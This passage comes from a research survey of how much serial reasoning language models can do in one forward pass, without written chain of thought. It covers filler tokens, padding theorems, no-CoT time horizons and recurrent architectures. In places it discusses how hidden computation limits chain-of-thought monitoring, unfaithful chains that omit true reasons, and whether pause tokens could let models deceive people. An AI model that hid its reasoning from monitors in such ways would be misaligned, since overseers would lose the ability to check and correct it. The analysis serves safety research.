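Written steps can't supply missing knowledge either. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (Yu, Gao and Zhang, 2025) shows that for a transformer with fixed precision to memorise N arbitrary questions and answers, its number of parameters must grow roughly in proportion to N, with or without a chain of thought. This makes sense because the model computes every written token from the question and its weights, so a chain can't add facts that neither contains. Yu and colleagues also suggest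 that chains probably have no effect on difficult problems without a known algorithm, but this goes beyond their result, which concerns storing answers rather than searching for them.

### Necessary work and honest explanation

A model may need its chain even if the chain is not a true account of its reasoning. He and colleagues stress that their theorems hold whether or not people can understand the text. In the cup example, the model could write each of the 120 orders as an arbitrary symbol. The chain would help the model just as much, but a reader who didn't know the code couldn't understand it.

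A chain can also affect the answer without being necessary. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 90.5% on ARC-Challenge both with and without a chain, but adding the chain changed 39 answers from wrong to right and 39 from right to wrong. When a single pass is enough for an answer, the chain may report the real reasons for it, or the model may have settled on it for reasons it never mentions. He and colleagues cite experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), which found that chains often leave out the true reasons for an answer.

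If a task needs more serial steps than a single forward pass can perform, the model has to write intermediate results into the text in some form, so the most serial tasks give people who monitor chains of thought the firmest guarantee. But a model can do anything that fits into one pass, such as combining two facts or choosing which approach to try, without writing it down.

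## Extra tokens that carry no content

When a row of dots replaces a model's chain of thought, the model still runs all its layers at every dot, so it does more computation before it answers, but the dots give it no information. Experimenters call such text filler or pause tokens, and theorists call it padding. The numbers from 1 to 300 in Greenblatt's multi-hop prompts served the same purpose.

### More positions, the same number of layers

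If a model with 60 layers reads 100 dots after a question, it computes 6,000 extra vectors, one for each dot at each layer. Because the dots are known in advance, the model can process them all together, one layer at a time. Information can travel from the question to one dot, then to another, and on to the answer, but each move takes it up a layer, so no route is longer than 60 layers, with or without dots. The dots therefore let the model do more work in parallel without increasing the number of steps it can do in sequence.

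The limit stays the same when the model writes the dots itself, in 100 separate passes. A written word such as "Texas" brings a result back to the first layer, whereas a token that is always a dot brings back nothing. (If the model could choose between different fillers, the choice could carry information, and the filler would become a chain of thought in code.)

Repeating the question also helps compensate for the attention mask, which prevents tokens from attending to later ones. Every position in the second copy can attend to the entire first copy, including a query at its end. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, prove that even blank tokens can make up for the mask. Given an unmasked transformer with ℓ layers and an input of n tokens, they construct a masked one with ℓ layers and ℓ · n blank tokens that gives the same outputs. The blank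 tokens form ℓ blocks, and each block reproduces one layer of the unmasked model by attending to the block before it.

Padding can therefore reduce the number of layers a task needs, although it doesn't add layers to the model. In the hunt with coloured envelopes, for example, a masked model needs about one layer per stage, while an unmasked model needs far fewer, so padding should help the masked model.

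### Models trained to use filler

The first tests on large models showed no benefit from filler tokens. Lanham and colleagues got a negative result with Claude. Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, later had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 produce unrelated text such as "a b c d e" before answering, and they did no better.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that this was not a limit in principle. Their main task, 3SUM, asks whether any three entries in a list of multi-digit numbers add up to a multiple of 10 in each digit position. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because the first digits of the last three entries add up to 10 (1 + 7 + 2), and so do their second digits (0 + 3 + 7).

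A list of 12 entries contains 220 triples but only 66 pairs. Each dot can hold the sum of one pair, and attention in the next layer can check whether a third entry completes the triple. The final position then only has to check whether any dot has a match. No sum depends on another, so the model can compute them all in parallel.

Pfau and colleagues trained four-layer transformers with 34 million parameters. On lists of 12 three-digit entries, the models reached 100% accuracy with dots. Models trained without dots reached 66%, which is close to guessing, despite training for five times as many steps. On lists of six entries, dots were unnecessary. In another test, they froze all of a trained model except its last attention layer and retrained that layer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the dots, so the vectors at the dots held useful results.

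In the second task, a model had to count the pairs in a list that add up to zero. A code disguised the digits, and only the last input token identified the code. The filler was a repeat of the list. The best of five runs scored 93.6% with the repeat and 78.7% without it. When the model wrote out the decoded entries, it scored 95.1%.

These gains depended on unusual training data. Models trained only on dots reached about 71% on lists of 14 entries, no better than without dots. To succeed, they also needed examples with the sums of pairs written out in a fixed order. When the written examples instead resembled human reasoning, with later steps depending on earlier results, eight of nine models learned nothing they could use with dots, and the ninth hardly used the dots. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit.

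Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, had used ordinary text instead. They inserted a special pause token at random places in the text while training a billion-parameter model, then fine-tuned it on nine tasks with 10 or 50 pauses before each answer. It beat a normally trained model on eight of the tasks, including by 18 percentage points on finding answers in a passage and by 8 on common-sense questions. Both models trained on the same total number of tokens, so the one with pauses trained on less real text.

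Pauses raised accuracy on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems only from 7.5% to 8.5%. Written steps had helped Cobbe and colleagues' larger model far more on the same benchmark, as we would expect if these problems need successive steps more than parallel work. When Goyal and colleagues added pauses only during fine-tuning, gains were smaller and less frequent, and arithmetic accuracy fell.

### What padding adds in theory

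A polynomial number of padding tokens can't take a transformer outside TC0. If the input grows from n tokens to n + n³, the circuit that simulates the transformer gets wider but no deeper, and its size is still polynomial in n. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that padded transformers can solve every problem in TC0, a question Pfau and colleagues had left open.

The proof uses the translation of transformers into logic from the section on single passes. Without padding, some logical sentences probably have no matching transformer, but with padding, every sentence has one. For example, the sentence "there are positions i, j and k whose entries add up to zero" contains three variables, so for an input of n entries, the construction appends n³ blank tokens, one for each way to choose the three positions. For 12 entries, that is 1,728 tokens.

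Each token first evaluates the innermost part of the sentence for its own choice of positions. To evaluate "there is a k", attention averages the results over the n tokens that agree on i and j. If at least one result is true, the average is at least 1/n, which the feedforward network can detect. For "most", the feedforward network compares the average with one half. Each level of the sentence takes one layer, so the number of layers depends on the sentence but not on the input length.

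Nobody has proved that transformers without padding fall short of TC0, so this theorem does not show that padding makes a difference. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves a difference for constant precision. When vector length grows in proportion to log n, transformers with a polynomial number of pause tokens can compute everything in AC0, while transformers without pause tokens can compute only part of it.

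In the construction, each pause token stands for a gate or a wire of the circuit. Two transformer layers imitate one level of gates by copying values onto the wires and then adding up the wires' values at each gate. Without pauses, each of these transformers can be imitated by some circuit with at most about n^k gates, with the same k for all of them. AC0 contains problems that need more gates than that, so transformers without pauses can't solve them.

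The proof allows different weights for every input length. If a single program with little memory has to generate all the weights, London and Kanade can prove a gain from pauses only for a fixed number of layers and more than polynomially many pauses. At log precision they have no proof of a gain, because strong lower bounds for TC0 are not known. They also prove that pauses cannot replace layers, since for any number of layers, padded transformers of constant precision can solve more problems with some larger number of layers.

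Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, investigated which design choices affect these results. They require only that each vector has at least on the order of log n bits in total, enough to tell n positions apart. With polynomial padding, the precision of the numbers then decides between the two classes:

| Bits per number | Problems a padded transformer can solve |
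|---|---|
| Constant | AC0, even if the vectors grow polynomially longer |
| Proportional to log n | TC0, even if the vectors have constant length |
| Polynomial in n | TC0 |

Soft and hard attention give the same results. Only precision and depth matter, including depth gained by repeating layers. Svete and colleagues conjecture that transformers with vectors of about log n bits need padding to reach all of AC0 or TC0. Attention over n positions makes about n² comparisons, but some problems in these classes probably need n³ or more parallel operations.

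London and Kanade also trained two-layer transformers on parity. With a mask and no pauses, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. Models without the mask were almost perfect up to 200 bits, and masked models with one pause per bit did better still. All the models were trained on extra labels as well as the final answer, but the labels differed. The unmasked models and those with pauses received labels stating whether the input contained at least one 1, at least two, and so on, while the masked model without pauses received the running parity. Some of the difference in accuracy may therefore come from the labels.

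### Gains in recent models

Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance* (December 2025) reports that newer models do benefit. This contradicts the negative results from 2023, and his multi-hop experiments pointed the same way. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found similar gains in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, when the models had to answer without a chain of thought. Each entry gives the accuracy without and then with filler:

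| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a number and add a given number | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Add the atomic numbers of two elements | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Recall a name and give one of its letters | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a short chain of equations | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

Kimi K2 received easier equations. Dots, numbers in order and the alphabet worked about equally well. Scrambled numbers or letters helped less, by about 10 percentage points on the first task. Filler before the question didn't help, which makes sense because the mask prevents those positions from attending to the question.

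Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, improved from 31% to 46% on the equations when the researchers suppressed its written reasoning and supplied filler. It also improved when it wrote the filler itself. But the effect is not universal among large models. Qwen 3 480B gained four points on the letter task and nothing on addition.

Pfau and colleagues' expectation that models would need specially designed examples is therefore out of date. Nobody has established what changed. Reinforcement learning on chains of thought is not required, because DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 were trained without it, according to Brauer and colleagues. The size of the change is also uncertain, because the 2023 tests used different tasks and the new prompts included five solved examples containing filler.

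### What happens at the dots

The results on equations seem to contradict the depth bound. In one example, the model has to double 50, subtract 21, double the result and subtract 29, which gives 129. Each step depends on the one before, yet filler tokens roughly doubled the accuracy of both models.

The bound is an upper limit, and these models perform well below it. About 60 layers should be plenty for four steps of arithmetic, and DeepSeek V3 already solved 31% of the problems without filler. Extra positions can help it use the same layers better, for instance by giving separate parts of the work their own vectors.

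Brauer and colleagues examined this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step to vectors from earlier layers to show which tokens they resemble. Without filler, the intermediate values of the equations appeared at the answer position, with earlier values in lower layers and later values in higher ones. With 25 dots, the values were spread over the dots, but later values still appeared in higher layers. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The dots thus seem to spread a single pass over more positions without restarting it, although this comparison covers only one task and relies on averaged patterns.

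When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers correctly, the first number was readable at early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered incorrectly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing.

To test whether the model uses this information, Brauer and colleagues replaced the stored keys and values at 100 dots with those from another question. The other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The dots therefore influence the answer but are not its only source.

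If filler tokens add only parallel computation, adding more of them should eventually stop helping. Brauer and colleagues found that accuracy first rises with the number of filler tokens, then levels off and eventually falls. He and colleagues' models remained at chance on the cup problem when given dots as filler.

None of this work appears in the text, but someone with access to the model's vectors can recover some of it. Brauer and colleagues collected the 50 tokens that stood out most at the dots and gave them, without the question, to another language model, which identified the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases. However, they chose tasks whose intermediate values are easy to name and counted only questions the first model had answered correctly.

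London and Kanade think there is limited risk that models will use pauses to deceive people, because pauses help only with problems that allow parallel computation and because training data mostly shows step-by-step reasoning. The second reason is weaker now that models benefit from filler without special training.

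## How much current models do without written steps

A score on cup moves or equations applies only to that task. To compare models across many tasks and several years, researchers need a common scale, and some use the time people take to do each task. A model's no-CoT time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in 50% of attempts without a chain of thought.

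### How researchers measure the horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced time horizons for models that can write out their reasoning. To measure the no-CoT version, researchers collect questions of varying difficulty, find out or estimate how long people take to solve each one, and make a model answer immediately. They then fit a logistic curve, which falls from almost 100% success on very short tasks to almost 0% on very long ones. Its equation is

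p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s),

where p is the probability that the model solves a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon, and s determines how steeply the curve falls. At t = h, the probability is one half for any s. With a horizon of three minutes and s = 1, a model would solve 75% of the tasks that take people one minute and 25% of those that take nine. So a three-minute horizon does not mean that a model can do everything a person can do in three minutes.

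Greenblatt applied this method to easy mathematics problems in December 2025 and put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 3.5 minutes. He had no measured human times, so he asked a language model to estimate them.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-5.5

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, June 2026) reports a much broader measurement, called "Think Fast". The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge, the use of software tools, and skills that matter for safety, such as hiding a message in ordinary text. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from reasoning in writing before they answered.

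The human times are for a person with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. Some benchmarks came with recorded times, and Ward and colleagues ran small trials for others. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest after seeing examples with known times.

GPT-5.5 had the longest horizon, about three minutes, but this estimate is very rough, with an interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The horizon of the leading models has doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. If this trend continued, the horizon would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Ward and colleagues got the intervals by repeating the calculation 10,000 times, each time with a new random selection of benchmarks, questions and answers.

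People spend time on things other than reasoning, so the study also measures how many tokens a reasoning model writes to solve each question. Ward and colleagues gave each question to o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, eight times and took the shortest chain of thought that led to a correct answer. By this measure, GPT-5.5's horizon is about 1,500 tokens, or two to three pages of text, and the horizon has doubled every 437 days (341 to 571). The researchers dropped questions that o3-mini never solved, but the tested models rarely solved those without a chain of thought either.

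The token measure avoids guesses about human speed but has its own weaknesses. On a multiple-choice question, the shortest successful chain may be one in which o3-mini guessed correctly early on. Reasoning models also restate questions, check results and try approaches that fail, so 1,500 tokens can contain far fewer than 1,500 steps that depend on one another. GPT-5.5 answers about half of such questions without written reasoning, so for those questions at least, most of what o3-mini wrote cannot have been necessary.

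Both horizons have grown more slowly than the horizon with written reasoning. Kwa and colleagues at METR found that the horizon with written reasoning doubled every 182 days on software tasks, so it quadruples in a year while the no-CoT horizon only doubles. Ward and colleagues explain that the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning. This would be expected if serial depth matters, since each written token adds another pass through all the layers, while the depth of a single pass grows only if developers change the network. But the comparison uses different sets of tasks, and 182 days lies inside the interval of 167 to 691 days, so the data don't rule out that the horizons with and without written reasoning have grown at the same rate.

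### Doubts about the trend

Ward and colleagues accept that some of their questions test factual recall. A model can answer these from memory of its training data without working anything out, so the horizon does not measure reasoning alone. When they analysed each subject area separately, the doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days, which makes it unlikely that memorised answers in one area produced the whole trend. But newer models may have memorised more in every area, and this check would not reveal that.

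The human times are another weak point, because some are Claude's guesses. Using only the questions with measured times gives a doubling time of 349 days, close to the main result, but the interval widens to between 166 and 1,883 days. The horizon could therefore be doubling anywhere from about twice a year to once every five years. The similarity of the two estimates is reassuring about Claude's guesses, but there are too few measured times to establish the growth rate on their own.

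The ban on reasoning may also make models look worse than they are. Recent models have learned to reason before they answer, so answering at once is unfamiliar to them. Better prompts could raise the scores, as could the filler tokens described in the previous section. Ward and colleagues therefore treat their figures as lower bounds on what models can do without visible reasoning.

Longer answers can have the opposite effect. A model that has to write a program can work out part of the solution in a comment or an early line and read it back, so the answer itself serves as a chain of thought. The main figures therefore come from questions with short answers, which leave almost no text to work in. The doubling time stayed roughly the same when Ward and colleagues added longer answers and multi-turn tasks, and when they left out any single model.

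The checks support a trend of roughly one doubling a year up to GPT-5.5 better than they do the horizon of any particular model. Only a few of the short-answer questions take people more than half an hour, and nearly all of those come from sabotage-detection tests. The suite was therefore poorly suited to measuring a model with a much longer horizon.

### GPT-6 Astra

Such a model came out within three months. In September 2026, members of the same team ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 of the benchmarks and reported the results in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. Their best guess for its horizon is 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range of 8 minutes to an hour. Even the bottom of that range is above the 7 minutes they had projected for 2028.

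Astra may not be a standard transformer. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes several AI safety experts' alarm at OpenAI's use of looped transformers in Astra. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the likely design lets the model apply the same forward pass several times before it produces a token. If so, Astra's results don't show how much a model can compute in a single pass through its layers. The next section discusses this design.

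The estimate is rough because placing the curve requires tasks so long that the model usually fails, and the suite has very few of these for Astra. Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 did so on four. On the short-answer benchmarks as they stand, the best fit gives a horizon of 2.5 hours, but the curve is almost flat, with s = 0.276. By the formula above, Astra would solve 80% of tasks that take people one minute and 50% of tasks that take them 2.5 hours. If its success rate at 2.5 hours were 55%, the horizon would double to about five hours. The 95% interval for the horizon starts at 13 minutes and has no useful upper bound.

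To get a usable number, the team added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every question. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Changing the number of imaginary benchmarks and the length of their tasks gave medians from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. Leaving out the benchmarks on which Astra's success hardly varied gave 9 minutes, which is probably too low because it discards many of Astra's best results.

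One commenter on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* objected that the data give no reason to expect a score of zero on two-hour tasks, and that a 60% success rate would not be surprising. The commenter thinks Astra has no well-defined horizon, because its success doesn't follow an S-shaped curve, but that if it had one, it would probably be above 8 minutes. This is a better reading of the evidence. The assumption about imaginary tasks largely determines the upper end of the team's range, so only the lower end is much evidence about Astra.

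Part of the increase over GPT-5.5 could also come from the prompt. The team told Astra to work in "immediate-recall mode" and give the answer as its first token, and report that this helped. The GPT-5.5 scores come from the earlier study, which used different prompts. Astra also got one attempt at each question, while the other models got eight. OpenAI doesn't offer a setting that switches off Astra's reasoning, but at the low reasoning setting with this prompt, Astra used no reasoning tokens.

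The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also found a large increase. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the institute measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra on competition mathematics, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The institute warned that the figure for Astra may be too high because some of the problems may have been in the training data. In OpenAI's own tests without reasoning, Astra could also do a much wider range of tasks, including some that require an immediate number, where the model can't move its reasoning into the rest of the answer.

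Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, at first suspected contamination too, and tested Astra on 24 prompts, many of them newly invented. One asks for a chemical element. To find it, the model has to know which inventor gave his name to Belgrade's airport, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Other versions replace "Belgrade" with longer and longer descriptions:

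| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Each score comes from 20 or 50 attempts at a single question, so the exact percentages mean little. But Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts, and memorised answers are unlikely to explain success on questions nobody had asked before. Contamination may have inflated the mathematics score, but it does not account for the whole improvement.

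### Why minutes of human work can fit into one pass

Subramani thinks that people who know the relevant facts would need less than two minutes for the questions Astra often missed. Yet Astra solves many mathematics problems that take people far longer. The same unevenness appears in the benchmark results. The table gives the accuracy of both models without written reasoning, and Astra's horizon on each benchmark separately:

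| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot sabotage in a record of an AI agent's actions | 56% | 54% | 2.6 hours |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% | 6 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% | 28 seconds |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |

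For sabotage, the percentages are the share of cases caught at a 1.5% false alarm rate. Many of the horizons have wide intervals, but the longest is more than 600 times the shortest. If human time measured serial depth, the horizons should be much closer together.

Some of the difference probably comes from reading. A person looking for sabotage has to read a long record line by line, which can take hours. A transformer processes all the lines in parallel, so most of the person's time doesn't correspond to serial steps in the model. This would also explain why Astra has such a long horizon on the task even though it does no better than GPT-5.5.

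Models can also replace steps with recall. Someone who adds the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time makes 99 additions, each needing the previous total. Someone who remembers the formula n(n + 1)/2 needs only one addition, one multiplication and one division. A language model is trained on far more formulas, standard problems and partial results than any person has seen, so it can often start much closer to the answer. This kind of recall works on new problems because it doesn't require the model to have memorized their answers.

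A network can also save sequential steps by searching in parallel. To find a factor of 2,021, a person might divide by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until reaching the fourteenth prime, 43, which works. None of these divisions depends on the others, so a network can in principle test all fourteen at the same depth and then pick the one that leaves no remainder. The person spends several minutes on a problem that needs only a few sequential steps.

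Even a chain of dependent steps may have a shortcut. Astra made no errors on a benchmark of chained lookups with up to ten hops, while GPT-5.5 scored 63%. If the prompt lists all the links, the doubling method that Sanford and colleagues described needs only five layers, in theory, to follow ten hops. Chains of facts stored in the weights are harder to shorten this way, which may be why Astra still fails on the longer versions of the airport question.

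Number puzzles leave less room for such savings. In KenKen, a player fills a grid so that no number repeats in a row or column and each marked group of squares gives a stated result. Each number the player fills in restricts the next, and a person can make several of these deductions in seconds. Low scores on KenKen and sudoku fit the idea that a single pass is limited mainly by how many dependent steps it can perform, but they don't prove it, since models may also have had little practice at solving such puzzles without writing.

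The horizons are compatible with the theorems about depth. The theorems limit what a single pass can compute as problems grow arbitrarily large, while a horizon averages over questions of ordinary size, many of which need a lot of work but few successive steps. Because the amount of work doesn't determine the number of successive steps, nobody can convert a 30-minute horizon into a number of serial steps.

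### Planning ahead in hidden states

The horizons measure what a model can finish in one pass, but a pass can also prepare for text the model has yet to write. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a clear case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. After a line of verse that ended in "grab it", the model's hidden states (the vectors inside the network) represented the possible rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written the first word of the next line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit", so the planned rhyme had influenced the words leading up to it.

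This plan reaches only one line ahead, and finding a rhyme takes few successive steps. Planning the result of a long calculation would be much harder, because the model would have to do the calculation first. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this on 12 kinds of task. They used Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. They took one hidden vector at each token of a chain of thought and trained a small separate network to predict the final answer from it. If the model works out the answer early, the predictions should be accurate long before the chain ends.

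In the parity task, the models counted through a list of digits to decide whether a given digit occurred an even or odd number of times. The whole list was in the prompt from the start, but predictions of the answer were correct only about half the time, the same as guessing, until the model had counted the last digit. Accuracy then jumped to 97% for the smaller model and 94% for Qwen3-32B. In a task that asks whether two points lie on the same loop, the answer also became readable only once the chain had traced a complete path or loop.

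On questions about general knowledge and common sense, the first few tokens of the chain gave some indication of the answer. But predictions based on these tokens were less accurate than the model's answers without a chain, so Xu and colleagues interpret them as a vague impression, not the result of planned reasoning. The hidden states also gave little information about later wording. For the smaller model, the top five predictions included the correct token more than half the time only for the next two tokens. Chain length was predictable mainly on tasks where it depends on input length.

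The method found early answers on easier questions, so its failure on parity is informative. The failure fits the theory that models can plan what they can compute in one pass, while the result of a longer calculation becomes available only as they write it. It doesn't prove that a model has no plan, because the plan might be spread over several positions or be in a form that the small network can't read.

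Xu and colleagues also used the early signal to decide when a chain of thought is worth writing. If the first five tokens allowed a confident prediction, they stopped the chain and had Qwen3-32B answer directly. With a strict confidence threshold, they cut the chain short for 16.2% of common-sense questions, 12.4% of exam questions and none of the parity problems, and average accuracy across all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

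## Recurrent designs and the dispute over hidden reasoning

In a standard transformer, only the sampled token passes from the top of the network back to the bottom. Other designs relax this restriction by running the same layers several times within a pass, feeding a vector from the last layer back into the first, or carrying a state from one token to the next inside a layer. All of them can lengthen a model's reasoning between one output token and the next. The gain can range from a factor of two to a factor of thousands, and the designs that gain the most are the slowest to train.

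### Repeating layers within a pass

The looped transformer goes back to *Universal Transformers* by Dehghani and colleagues (2019), which replaced the stack of different layers with a single layer run repeatedly. A network that runs all 60 of its layers twice can perform a chain of computation up to 120 layers long in each pass, while storing weights for only 60.

Geiping and colleagues (2025) trained a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. Two of its eight layers read the input, four repeat, and two produce the output. With 32 repetitions, a pass is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers deep. They varied the number of repetitions at random during training, so users can choose it when they run the model. Accuracy on reasoning benchmarks rose with extra repetitions, up to about the computation an ordinary 50-billion-parameter model would need.

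Looping saves memory but not computation, because each repetition takes as much arithmetic as a pass through separate layers. Training can still process all the positions of a text in parallel. Mozer and colleagues list methods for adding loops to a finished model, some with a little further training and some with none. They suggest that these methods work because each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, which keeps the representations in different layers similar. The back-patching experiment on two-hop questions, which sent a vector through some layers a second time, relied on the same similarity.

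Repeating a transformer's layers a fixed number of times does not take it outside TC0, because the equivalent circuit becomes deeper only by a constant factor. To go beyond TC0, the number of repetitions has to grow with the input length n. Svete and colleagues proved that a transformer with log precision, a polynomial number of padding tokens and about (log n)^d repetitions can solve the problems in TC^d and no others. TC^d is the class for circuits with counting gates whose depth grows as (log n)^d. At constant precision, the circuits lack counting gates and the class is AC^d. For a million tokens, d = 1 means about 20 repetitions and d = 2 about 400.

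The case d = 1 already covers the five cups and logical formulas. Even with larger values of d, such models probably can't solve every problem in P, whereas models with written chains of polynomial length can. Mozer and colleagues add that looping does not let a model track a changing state indefinitely. If the model makes the updates one at a time, it still runs out of layers, though later than it would without looping.

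Loops can also replace written steps. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) construct a transformer that simulates a simple computer and repeats its block L times per written token, with each repetition carrying out one step of the computation. With L = 10, a computation of 10,000 steps takes 1,000 written tokens, and a reader sees only every tenth state. The amount of text therefore may not reflect how much serial work a model has done.

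Their proof assumes the cache holds the right entries at the start, and it does not address training. Zhou and Lu suspect real models would have trouble learning this, because predicting the next token gives no direct feedback on the steps the text leaves out.

Looping makes a much larger difference when the repetitions share a cache. Normally, each repetition has its own, so the second repetition at one token reads only what the second repetition produced at earlier tokens, and information still moves up a layer each time it passes to a later token. Geiping and colleagues also proposed a shared cache, which saves memory. The first repetition at a new token could then read results from the last repetition at the previous token. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, warn that the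 longest hidden chain in this variant grows in proportion to the length of the text.

### Feeding vectors back as inputs

Coconut, which Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2024, skips written tokens during part of the reasoning. The model feeds the last layer's output vector back into the first layer as the next input, and returns to writing words after a number of these steps. A thousand steps run a thousand passes in sequence, as a thousand written tokens would, but the reasoning is hidden. Each vector can also carry far more information than a token.

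The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues (August 2026) keeps the text and passes vectors alongside it. A reader would still see an ordinary chain of thought, but the vectors could carry results from the top of the network to the bottom at every token. Sheffield and colleagues note that this hidden chain of computation can run through the entire context.

These designs lose the main advantage of transformers in training. A model with 60 layers normally processes all positions of a 1,000-token training text together, in 60 successive layers. If each token needs the final vector from the token before, the same text takes 60,000 successive layers. The total arithmetic may be similar, but most of the hardware sits idle. Mozer and colleagues argue that this loss of parallelism is unavoidable for any model that can update a state in arbitrary ways for an unlimited time. To reduce the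 slowdown, they propose training an ordinary transformer first and adding recurrence only in a later stage. Developers could also send the error signal back through only a limited number of steps.

There is some evidence that the extra steps improve prediction. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (Shen, 2026) studies models that already feed a vector from each token into the computation of the next. Adding one hidden "thought token" after every ordinary token doubles the number of layers the model runs per word. The comparison model has twice as many separate layers and no thought tokens, so it runs the same number of layers per word.

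For models with 16 and 20 layers, the thought token gave 67% and 81% of the improvement that came from doubling the layers, with about 48% fewer parameters than the doubled models. The remaining gaps were 0.006 and 0.004 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Doubling the layers therefore improved prediction by only about 0.02 bits per byte. The figures average over all kinds of text, most of which requires little serial reasoning, so they don't show how much thought tokens help with long calculations.

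Unlike a filler dot, a thought token brings a whole vector back to the first layer.

### Carrying a state along the sequence

Older recurrent networks update their state with a nonlinear function at every token, so they have to process tokens in order. State-space models such as Mamba use a linear update, which multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a term that depends on the new token. A computer can combine two linear updates into one before it knows the state, so training can process tokens in parallel.

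In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that common state-space models stay inside TC0. Although these models have a state, they can't track the five cups at every length unless TC0 equals NC1, and in this respect they are no better than ordinary transformers.

The reason is that Mamba's matrices are diagonal, so they can only scale each entry of the state separately. Suppose the state is a list of five numbers, one per cup. To swap the first two cups, the matrix would have to exchange the first two entries, which scaling can't do. The final arrangement of the cups also depends on the order of the shuffles, whereas a series of scalings gives the same result in any order.

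DeltaNet, another linear design, uses matrices of the form I − βkkᵀ, where I leaves the state unchanged, k is a vector of length one, and β is a number. The model computes k and β from the token. With β = 1, the update erases the part of the state that points in the direction of k. With β = 2, it reverses that part. Take k = (1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/√2 and β = 2. For the first two entries, the calculation is

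| Entry of the state | Before | Part to subtract | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | a | a − b | b |
| Second | b | b − a | a |

The other three entries stay the same, so this is exactly a swap. The original DeltaNet could not do this because it kept β between 0 and 1, but Grazzi and colleagues (2025) extended the range. Any rearrangement of five cups can be made with at most four swaps, so a model that can make several such updates per token, as DeltaProduct does, can follow any move. Mozer and colleagues report that RWKV-7 and PaTH attention, which build on DeltaNet, also track states that ordinary transformers cannot, and compete with them as language models.

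The gain in depth is modest, because a model can be trained in parallel only if a fairly shallow computation gives the same result. Sheffield and colleagues write that a Mamba model usually runs one token at a time, but a parallel version needs only logarithmically more depth than a comparable transformer. For DeltaNet, the extra depth grows as a power of the logarithm. That is enough for the cups, which need only logarithmic depth. It is probably not enough to run an arbitrary program, so we can't infer much from the label "recurrent" about how long a model can reason without writing.

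### Measuring opaque serial depth

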